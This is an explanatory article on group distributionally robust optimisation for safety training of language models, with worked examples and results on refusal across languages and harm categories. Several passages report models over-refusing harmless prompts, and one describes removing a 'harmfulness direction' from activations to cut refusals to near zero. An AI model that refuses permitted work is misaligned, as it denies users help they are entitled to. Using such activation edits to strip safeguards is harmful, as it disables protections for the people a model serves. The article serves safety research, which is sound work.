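# Choosing the groups for worst-case safety training of language models

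## Average and worst-group objectives in safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, while still answering harmless ones. Developers usually train the model to lower the harm averaged over a large set of prompts. A model trained this way can refuse almost everything it should refuse and still fail on one kind of prompt, such as requests in a language that makes up a small part of the data. Worst-group training instead divides the prompts into groups, by language, type of harm or some other rule, and trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it handles worst. Its value depends heavily on the developer's choice of partition, the rule that assigns every training example to exactly one group.

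### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus. This does not make it refuse anything reliably, so developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. The simplest examples are demonstrations, in which a harmful request is followed by a suitable refusal that the model learns to reproduce. Preference pairs carry more information because they give two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes safety data in which the chosen answer can be a refusal and the rejected answer a reply with harmful content.

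Developers use such pairs in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second network, called a reward model, to score chosen answers above rejected ones. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Some also add a cost model, which scores only how harmful an answer is, and keep that score under a limit while they raise the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring network. It takes less computation, but according to *Suan* (2026), DPO and related methods frequently cause over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests.

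A single number cannot describe a model's safety because models can also over-refuse, meaning they decline harmless prompts. The refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines, should be high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. A model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts but be useless. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

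A related measure, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. It and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, since a model can avoid harm without refusing, for example by giving general safety advice. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models with "safe-completions", which aim for a safe answer, whether or not that answer is a refusal. Its main metric for GPT-5.6 therefore checks whether the output breaks the content policy. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a similar "harmless response rate" from the company's own tests. On policy-violating requests, the rate was 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4.

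### How an average hides a group

All of these rates depend on the mixture of prompts in the test. Take 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 950 are in English and 50 in Yoruba, a language of West Africa. Suppose that the model refuses 99% of the English prompts and 40% of the Yoruba ones. The overall refusal rate is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 96%.

Harmful requests in Yoruba succeed more than half the time, but the overall rate of 96% makes the model look fairly safe. Raising the English rate by one percentage point increases the overall rate as much as raising the Yoruba rate by 19 points, so a developer who watches the overall rate has little reason to work on Yoruba.

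Tests of real models show the same pattern. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% on violating requests, 1.4 points below the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference came from one category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Because this gap of more than 20 points lowered the overall rate by only 1.4 points, the category can hold no more than about 7% of the prompts. Anthropic had only just added it to the tests as a separate category.

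Developers already measure safety by group. OpenAI, for instance, compared GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor in each category and found a significant difference only for gore and disallowed sexual content. Worst-group training uses groups in the training objective as well as in evaluation.

### The two objectives

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the answers it should give. Write L_g(θ) for the mean loss on group g when the model has parameters θ, n_g for the number of examples in that group and n for the number in the whole dataset. The average objective, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is

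minimise over θ: Σ_g (n_g / n) · L_g(θ).

Each group counts in proportion to its size. The worst-group objective ignores size and looks only at the largest of the group losses:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ).

The average and worst-group objectives can rank the same models in opposite order. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.10 in English and 1.20 in Yoruba, while model B has a loss of 0.30 in English and 0.50 in Yoruba. If 95% of the data is in English, A's average loss is 0.155 and B's is 0.310, so the average objective favors A. The worst-group objective favors B because B's highest loss is 0.50 and A's is 1.20. But B's loss in English is three times A's, so whether the improvement in Yoruba is worth it depends on how much harm the extra English failures do.

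There is a second way to write the worst-group objective, and the standard algorithm relies on it. Let q_g be a weight for each group, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to one. Then the objective is the same as

minimise over θ: max over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ),

because a weighted mean can never exceed its largest member, and reaches it when all the weight sits on the worst group. In this form the objective guards against every test distribution that mixes the groups in any proportions, including one made up entirely of Yoruba prompts. Those distributions together form the uncertainty set. The proportions in the training data often carry little meaning in any case. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), which deals with medical data, notes that they reflect how often each combination of tests happened to be ordered, and that clinical practice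 may change. The languages in a safety dataset likewise depend on where its makers collected prompts.

The protection covers only mixtures of the groups. If Yoruba prompts about drugs become more common within the Yoruba group, the new distribution lies outside the uncertainty set. Methods that need no groups guard against wider sets of distributions, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that such sets can make models overly pessimistic by preparing them for implausible distributions. Groups let a developer build prior knowledge about likely failures into the set.

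### Group DRO step by step

The same paper introduced the now common algorithm for the worst-group objective, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It alternates between two updates, one to the weights of the groups and one to the model:

1. Start with equal weights, so that each of m groups has q_g = 1/m.
2. Compute the current loss of each group on a sample of its examples.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where the step size η sets how fast the weights move.
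4. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to one again.
5. Change the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the weighted loss, then return to step 2.

In the published version, each round draws a single example and multiplies only the weight of that example's group before the division. The table instead updates all groups at once, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It covers two rounds with three languages and uses η = 0.5, a large value chosen to make the changes in weight visible. The losses are invented, and those in round 2 assume that the model update after round 1 improved performance on Swahili and Yoruba but worsened it somewhat on English.

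| | English | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Loss in round 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Multiplier exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.105 | 1.350 | 2.014 |
| Weight after round 1 | 0.247 | 0.302 | 0.451 |
| Loss in round 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Multiplier exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.162 | 1.284 | 1.568 |
| Weight after round 2 | 0.208 | 0.281 | 0.511 |

Yoruba's weight keeps rising in round 2 even though its loss has fallen from 1.40 to 0.90. The multipliers accumulate, so a group's weight depends on the sum of its losses so far, which is 2.30 for Yoruba and 0.50 for English. Yoruba's share begins to shrink only when its loss drops below roughly the weighted average loss across the groups. If all groups had the same loss, their multipliers would be equal and the weights would not change.

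An earlier algorithm picked the single worst group at each round. Sagawa and colleagues found that adjusting the group weights gradually makes training more stable, and they proved an upper bound on the error for convex losses (bowl-shaped, without separate valleys). The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, and it grows slightly faster than proportionally with the number of groups. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the bound is only a guide, but it gives a first reason to limit the number of groups. For the same number of passes through the data, the running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

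Group DRO has since become a standard tool, and its groups can change during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups reasoning problems by how often the current model solves them, so a problem changes group as the model improves.

### When the training data fit perfectly

The first result that Sagawa and colleagues reported was a failure, in classifiers trained before safety training of chat models existed in its present form. Each of their datasets contained a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in training but not in use. Waterbirds had 4,795 composite photographs to be sorted into waterbirds and landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared in front of water. CelebA had 162,770 portraits of celebrities to be sorted by whether the person had blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. MultiNLI had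 206,175 pairs of sentences to be sorted by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" tended to go with contradiction. The researchers made one group for each combination of label and shortcut feature. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, had 56 photographs.

Networks trained on the average objective until they fit the training data completely did well on average on new examples, with accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI. Their worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the groups, was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but barely improved it on CelebA and MultiNLI.

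This happens because a large network can memorise its training set. Once its loss is close to zero on every example, the average and worst-group objectives are both near their minimum, and reweighting the groups has almost no effect. The network has memorised the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, but it still classifies new photographs by their background.

Regularisation techniques, which keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly, fixed this. The researchers tried a much stronger penalty on large parameters (10,000 times the usual setting for Waterbirds) and also early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples, in per cent.

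| | Average objective, full training | Group DRO, full training | Average objective, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

In the two image datasets, regularisation alone made the average objective perform worse on the rare groups. When a network cannot fit all the data, the average objective sacrifices accuracy on the smallest group, while group DRO spreads the errors across all groups. Average accuracy fell by about 1 to 3 points under group DRO. With both methods tuned, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher by roughly 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Later papers often cite these gains as "10 to 40 points".

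A simpler approach is to sample all groups equally often and keep their weights fixed. This came close to group DRO on the image datasets, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds, but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training. Equal sampling corrects for differences in group size, but some groups are harder to learn for other reasons. Small groups also generalise worse. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest Waterbirds group, but by only 1.0 for the largest. Adding C/√n_g, which is larger for smaller groups, to each group's loss raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

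Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that safety training of language models still suffers from severe overfitting. A developer who adds group weights to DPO and trains until the model ranks the preferred response well above the other in every training pair may therefore see little benefit in the languages or categories that need it.

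### A test under scarce data

The benchmarks of 2019 had at least dozens of examples in each group and usually over a thousand. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, studied how such methods perform with far fewer by comparing five ways of correcting image classifiers that had already learned a shortcut. In eight of their nine test cases, the training set had 800 images, with 8 in each minority group, and the validation set, used to choose settings, had 2 from each.

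With correct group labels, group DRO raised the mean of the group accuracies in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 17.3 points. Worst-group accuracy rose in eight cases and fell from 7.3% to 4.8% in the other. On tissue images from two hospitals, it rose from 9.2% to 53.9% in one version of the dataset. For blond hair, where gender was the shortcut, it rose by 1.2 and 2.4 points. A method that generates altered images for an expert to relabel did better overall, with the best mean accuracy in six of the nine cases.

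Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data to achieve this benefit, and at times over a thousand, whereas ordinary training usually settled well before 300. Each pass took only slightly longer than usual and no run exceeded two hours, but the training set was only 800 small images, and that many passes would take far more computation with a large language model. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO after ordinary training, to networks that already mostly fitted the training set, and they suspect that the remaining losses were too small for it to have much effect. Their results therefore probably understate what group DRO does when used from the start of training.

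### From classifiers to preference pairs

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, carried the worst-group objective over to preference pairs. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method.) They start from the DPO loss. For a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, let

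h = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)],

where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under a frozen copy from before preference training. The quantity h is zero at the start and grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The loss for the pair is −log σ(β · h), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly h counts. At h = 0 the loss is log 2, about 0.69, and it approaches zero as h grows.

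The group version takes the mean of this loss within each group and minimises the largest:

minimise over π: max_g of the mean of −log σ(β · h) over the pairs in group g.

The algorithm is group DRO with one adjustment. It draws pairs in proportion to group size and multiplies each loss by N/N_g, the size of the whole dataset divided by that of the group. In the example with 950 English and 50 Yoruba prompts, a Yoruba pair would be drawn rarely but its loss would be multiplied by 20, so the small group would not be at a disadvantage. The method also adds the group's name or description to the prompt, whereas Sagawa and colleagues did not give the model the group. This difference matters little for languages, because the prompt already reveals them, but it matters a good deal for groups that a deployed system could not identify.

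For a realistic test, the researchers used survey questions on politics, religion and other topics, with answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had between 309 and 712 questions. The preferred answer was the most popular one in the country, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other options. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with a variant of the loss that resists overfitting. Over five runs, the group version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst country than the ordinary version, and the gap between countries narrowed. The paper shows these results only in charts, without exact figures. The weights rose for the two countries on which the model had been least accurate before preference training, as the method is designed to do.

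This is evidence that the algorithm works on preference pairs in a language model, but it is weak evidence about safety because the test included no harmful requests. Ramesh and colleagues suggest helpfulness and harmlessness as possible groups. A group of harmless prompts would help in safety training, because a model that refused everything would do worst on that group, and the algorithm would then give the group more weight and discourage the refusals. In the published conference version, they also concede that their method has no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty, and that it often improves performance on the worst group but lowers the average or performance on the best group.

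A lower group loss does not guarantee better answers either. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which studies models that assign codes and sub-codes to their input, standard group weighting lowered the average group loss, but the two accuracy scores were 2.11 and 1.35 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. In safety training, researchers therefore have to measure refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts in every group to tell whether the method has worked.

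### What a partition must supply

Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example. A program can label languages quite reliably, but labels for less visible properties can be poor. Delzer and Bender measured the effect of poor labels using an automatic method that clusters images by the regions the classifier relies on. In one dataset, only 20% of the images it placed in a minority group belonged there, and in four of the nine cases its labels were too bad to use. On one version of the hospital images, group DRO with correct labels raised the original classifier's worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%, while group DRO with the automatic labels lowered it to 38.6%.

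Every group also needs enough examples for training and validation. Eight images cannot represent all blond men, and with two validation images a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes the choice of settings nearly random. Finer partitions leave even fewer examples in each group. Dividing 10,000 prompts into 20 languages gives 500 per group on average, and dividing each language into 20 types of harm leaves 25.

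Labels and numbers are of no use if the groups do not follow the model's failures. In the tests of Claude Mythos Preview described in *Section 8*, results differed minimally across seven languages, from Arabic to Russian, but more than a quarter of the requests about illegal substances got through. Group DRO with a partition by language would have had seven nearly equal losses and left the weights nearly equal. Partitioning by type of harm would have put the weight where the failures were. A misspecified partition, whose groups do not match the subpopulations on which the model fails, can also do harm by steering training towards the wrong examples.

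## Languages as groups: refusal in 23 languages

Safety data is easiest to group by language, because developers who translate a set of prompts know the language of every copy. Grouping by language is also plausible, because models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little text on the web. But developers cannot tell from a refusal rate alone why a model fails in a language, and whether more weight on that language would help depends on the reason.

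### Refusal across three tiers

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusal in 23 languages with three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Gemma-2-9B from Google and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. They sorted the languages into tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages, including English, Polish and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. The seven medium-resource languages, including Arabic and Hindi, each make up between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%.

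The test had 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language, translated from English with Google Translate. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the models refused.

| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, Qwen | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Harmful prompts, Gemma | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Harmful prompts, Llama | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Harmful prompts, mean of the three | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |
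| Harmless prompts, mean of the three | 1.1 | 1.7 | 9.8 |

Refusal of harmful prompts halves from the top tier of languages to the bottom, while refusal of harmless prompts stays below 10%. The true drop is probably a little larger. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled which answers were refusals, and people who checked 600 of its labels in the low-resource languages disagreed with 45. Of those 45 answers, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly labeled 32 as refusals.

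Refusal rates can differ widely between languages in the same tier. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful prompts in Japanese, compared with an average of 86.4% in the other nine high-resource languages. In the low-resource tier, Gemma refused 86.2% in Swahili but 54.9% in Burmese, and Qwen refused 4.4% in Amharic. If a developer used the three tiers as groups and losses were higher where refusal rates were lower, group DRO would put most of the weight on the low-resource tier. Japanese would get very little weight because it is one of ten languages in the safest tier, even though Llama refuses less often in Japanese than in the average medium-resource language. If each language were its own group, the developer could see the problem with Japanese.

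Harmless prompts also need their own groups. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, the highest rate among the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. Yoruba ranks fifth by the difference between the two rates, which a developer who looked only at harmful prompts would miss. Covering both kinds of prompt in 23 languages takes 46 groups.

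### Harmfulness that the model encodes but does not act on

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered it and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases. Aziz and colleagues therefore examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference:

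v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

Here μ is an average activation, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of one. The vector v points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones. A new prompt with activation h gets the harmfulness score s = h · v, which measures how far h lies along v. The researchers computed v from only the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other thirteen.

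If the models encoded nothing about harm in Khmer, a randomly chosen harmful Khmer prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about half the time. In most languages this probability was above 0.85, and several languages had a high probability but a low refusal rate. The direction also affects refusal, since removing it from the activations cut the refusal rate for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models.

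The level of the scores changes in the low-resource languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5, and that harmful prompts score about 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless ones score about 1 in English and 0 in Khmer. The model could then separate the two kinds of Khmer prompt perfectly and still answer most of the harmful ones. Consistent with this, adding a multiple of v to the activations restored many refusals, and the lower tiers needed a larger multiple.

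The separation may overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmful prompts came from collections of attacks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so some of the difference in score could reflect topic or style. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the models lack the relevant information in these languages.

### A repair with 32 examples of each kind

If the main fault is a threshold in the wrong place, a few examples in the target language should be enough to move it. Aziz and colleagues tested this without changing the models' parameters:

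1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, and use them together to describe each prompt by ten scores.
2. Train a simple classifier on those scores, using prompts in the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.
3. When a new prompt arrives, add the harmfulness direction to the activations if the classifier labels it harmful, and remove the direction if it labels it harmless.

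The next table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| | Original model | High-resource examples only | With 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Across the models, the full repair raised refusal of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusal of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. For Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came from examples in other languages. Llama got worse until the classifier was given examples in the target language.

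The repair also left many failures. For Qwen, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts, but 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts received the added direction and still got no refusal. For Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had mislabelled. So two models with low refusal in the same language can need different remedies.

The researchers also calibrated the classifier on one low-resource language and tested it on the others, which helps in deciding whether to merge small languages into one group. They used the F1 score, which combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For Gemma, F1 was 0.912 on the calibration language and 0.908 on the others, but it fell from 0.843 to 0.792 for Qwen and from 0.804 to 0.628 for Llama. Merging the languages would therefore lose little for Gemma and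 a good deal for Llama. Language family and script did not predict how well calibration on one language carried over to another, so grouping languages by family has no clear advantage.

### A falling average and a rising failure rate

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models, which Aziz and colleagues did not do, and report the results for each language in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. They trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in those four languages and six more, using 315 harmful prompts per language from the MultiJail benchmark. The table gives the attack success rate against Qwen-3-8B, in per cent, before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers, and after the researchers' own method.

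| | Original model | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | 13.65 | 4.44 | 0.63 |
| Chinese (trained) | 6.35 | 2.54 | 0.95 |
| Arabic (trained) | 12.70 | 3.81 | 1.90 |
| Bengali (trained) | 22.22 | 8.89 | 4.76 |
| Italian | 13.97 | 6.03 | 1.59 |
| Vietnamese | 10.48 | 4.76 | 2.22 |
| Korean | 13.33 | 5.71 | 2.86 |
| Thai | 9.52 | 2.54 | 2.86 |
| Swahili | 94.92 | 96.19 | 63.81 |
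| Javanese | 19.68 | 35.87 | 17.46 |
| Average | 21.68 | 17.08 | 9.90 |

Fine-tuning lowered the average across the ten languages by 4.6 points, but the results differed widely between languages. The average over the eight languages other than Swahili and Javanese fell from 12.8% to 4.8%, while the rate in Swahili stayed near 95% and the rate in Javanese almost doubled. The increase in Javanese may depend on the prompts, since the rate fell slightly, from 18.00% to 16.60%, on a second test with 500 translated prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

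Group DRO over the four training languages could not have put weight on Swahili or Javanese, because neither was in the data. Bengali, which would probably have received the most weight, improved under ordinary fine-tuning anyway. Grouping by language protects only the languages the developer has collected examples for.

In self-distillation, the model acts as its own teacher. One copy gets the harmful prompt in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. A second copy gets only the target-language prompt and is trained to match the first copy's probabilities for each next word fragment, so nobody has to write answers in any language. The method lowered the rate in every language, but the rate for Swahili was still 63.81%.

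Most of that remaining figure comes from invalid answers. Qin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer was either unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not natural language). After self-distillation, 57.14% of the Swahili answers were invalid and only 6.67% were unsafe. Qin and colleagues don't give this split for the original or the fine-tuned model, so the share of harmful answers within the 95% is unknown. In one example, the original model mistook a Swahili question about selling sex for one about money for a wedding, then repeated the same few words over and over.

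Fine-tuning seems to have made the model's Swahili worse. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili fell from 42.72% to 28.76%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its accuracy in English rose slightly. According to the researchers, invalid answers are a large problem only for the Qwen models in Swahili. LLaMA-3-8B originally gave mostly harmful answers in Swahili, with an attack success rate of 69.52%.

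### Telling poor comprehension from poor safety

Whether a language looks safe can depend on how researchers count nonsensical answers. Qin and colleagues count them as successful attacks, so a language that the model cannot handle looks dangerous. The same language would look safe in a study that counts only harmful answers as successes, but unsafe in one that counts refusals, because nonsense is not a refusal.

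In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) separated these cases with a comprehension rate, the share of all prompts for which the answer shows that the model understood the request. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts in English and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers scored the answers of six models separately for harm and comprehension. The reported rates come from a sample of 2,160 answers, about 120 per model in each language. The rates for four of the models, in per cent, illustrate the main patterns.

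| | Language | Refusal rate | Attack success rate | Comprehension rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69 | 13 | 98 |
| | Yoruba | 55 | 6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47 | 18 | 50 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 41 | 72 |
| Qwen3-32B | English | 34 | 13 | 99 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 21 | 34 | 82 |
| | Yoruba | 0 | 11 | 8 |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B both refused about 1% of the Yoruba prompts, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mini understood most of them and answered 41% harmfully, which is a failure of safety. Qwen3-32B understood only 8% and gave almost no harmful answers, so its attack success rate alone would make it look like the safest of the four models in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the prompts and still refused more than half, so its low attack success rate reflects real safety.

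Dividing the attack success rate by the comprehension rate does not show how often a model misbehaves when it understands a prompt, because a model can also give harmful answers to prompts it has not understood. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%. The comprehension scores may also be too low for models that refuse often. GPT-4o mini scored 50% in English, lower than in Yoruba, while refusing 47% of the English prompts, and the annotators may have scored many of its short refusals as showing no understanding. Testing comprehension on harmless questions would avoid that problem.

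In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) use item response theory, a family of statistical models designed for scoring exams. They fit separate terms for three factors that a single attack success rate combines: a model's general robustness, the difficulty of each prompt and the difficulty of processing each language.

The three models in the study of 23 languages answered between 23% and 35% of questions correctly on a four-option exam in four of the study's low-resource languages, which is close to guessing. Some of their failures to refuse may therefore be confused answers. But Gemma scored only 28.9% on the exam in Swahili and still refused 86.2% of the harmful Swahili prompts, so a model can evidently refuse requests in a language even if it does poorly on an exam in that language.

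In worst-group training, whether extra weight on a language helps depends on why the model fails in it. If a model understands Yoruba but answers harmful requests, more weight on Yoruba refusals addresses the fault directly. If it cannot read Yoruba, the same examples may teach it to refuse anything in the language, and it first needs training on ordinary Yoruba text.

### Training in one language or many

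A developer with language labels can choose a fixed mixture of languages instead of using adaptive weights. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) compared several fixed mixtures in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They used DPO to train versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from which others had removed the tendency to refuse. The table shows the average attack success rate over the 12 languages and the rate in the worst language, in per cent.

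| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, average | 8B, worst language | 70B, average | 70B, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 79.0 (Polish) | 67.9 | 88.9 (Polish) |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5 | 6.2 (Latvian) | 5.1 | 19.8 (Slovenian) |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 3.2 | 5.7 (Lithuanian) | 2.9 | 11.1 (Slovenian) |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 5.3 (Latvian) | 2.0 | 8.3 (Polish) |
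| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.5 | 9.2 (Slovak) | 0.5 | 1.5 (Slovenian) |

An equal share of every language was clearly best for the 70B model, and the difference was greatest in the worst language. In the figures Krasnodębska and colleagues report for the 8B model, the equal mixture was the worst of the four, both on average and in the worst language, although they write that it gave the lowest rates for both models. The mixtures also differ in size by up to a factor of 12, so differences in the results could come from the number of languages or the amount of data.

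The 8B model trained only on English often replied in English to prompts in other languages, and the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Its low attack success rate therefore includes refusals that some users could not read. The training pairs contained only harmful prompts, so the attack success rates do not measure over-refusal.

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs in each. Refusal learned in English transferred well, with attack success rates of at most 6.2% in any language. After training on Latvian, however, the rate in English was still 35.0%. Training on one language tended to help with closely related ones. The rate in Portuguese was 1.9% after training on Spanish, and the rate in Spanish was 2.1% after training on Portuguese.

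These runs reveal a difficulty for worst-group training, because the language that is failing may not be the one whose data would help it most. The attack success rate in Latvian was 8.1% after training on Latvian but 6.2% after training on English. English data also worked better than the language's own data for Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian, though not for Czech or Slovenian. When Latvian has the highest loss, group DRO increases the weight of the Latvian examples, but in this model more English examples might have helped Latvian more.

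### Bringing other languages level with English

*Multilingual Reward Gap Optimization*, the method described in *MPO* (2025), makes use of the safety that a model already has in its strongest language. For a prompt x with safe answer y_w and harmful answer y_l, the reward gap is

RG = (1/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x),

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. A large gap means that the model gives the safe answer a much higher probability per token. The method takes the gap in the dominant language, usually English, as a target and minimises the mean of

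(β · RG_other − RG_dominant)²

over translated pairs, where β scales the gap in the other language. A further term keeps the model's internal representations of the dominant language close to their original values.

The loss partly resembles a worst-group objective because it squares the distance between each pair's scaled gap and the English gap. Doubling that distance quadruples the pair's contribution, so languages far behind English have more influence on training. But the loss is still a mean over all pairs, and its target is only as good as the model's behaviour in English.

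In Qin and colleagues' comparison, the method gave Qwen-3-8B a lower average attack success rate than fine-tuning did (12.44% against 17.08%) and lowered the rate for Swahili to 72.38%. We can learn more about the choice of objective from the LLaMA-3-8B results.

| | Average of ten languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.21 | 69.52 (Swahili) |
| Fine-tuning | 8.48 | 50.79 (Swahili) |
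| Reward-gap optimisation | 11.84 | 22.22 (Bengali and Javanese) |
| Self-distillation on the model's own answers | 2.03 | 5.08 (Javanese) |

A developer comparing averages would choose fine-tuning over reward-gap optimisation, even though reward-gap optimisation is better by more than 28 points on the worst language. Reward-gap optimisation did make results worse in Bengali, where the rate rose from 13.97% to 22.22%, and in English, where it rose from 2.54% to 5.40%. Fine-tuning did greater damage that these rates don't show, reducing average accuracy on the multilingual knowledge test from 48.17% to 17.65%. Self-distillation improved both the average and the worst language without group weights and left the knowledge score almost unchanged, so a better source of training signal can matter more than the weighting.

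### Worst-group training over languages

Direct evidence on group DRO with languages as the groups is lacking. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, and none of the training methods it describes minimises the loss on the worst-performing language. The methods change the data, transfer behaviour from a stronger language or edit a model's internal parts. The closest test is still that of Ramesh and colleagues, who grouped survey answers by country and did not test harmful requests.

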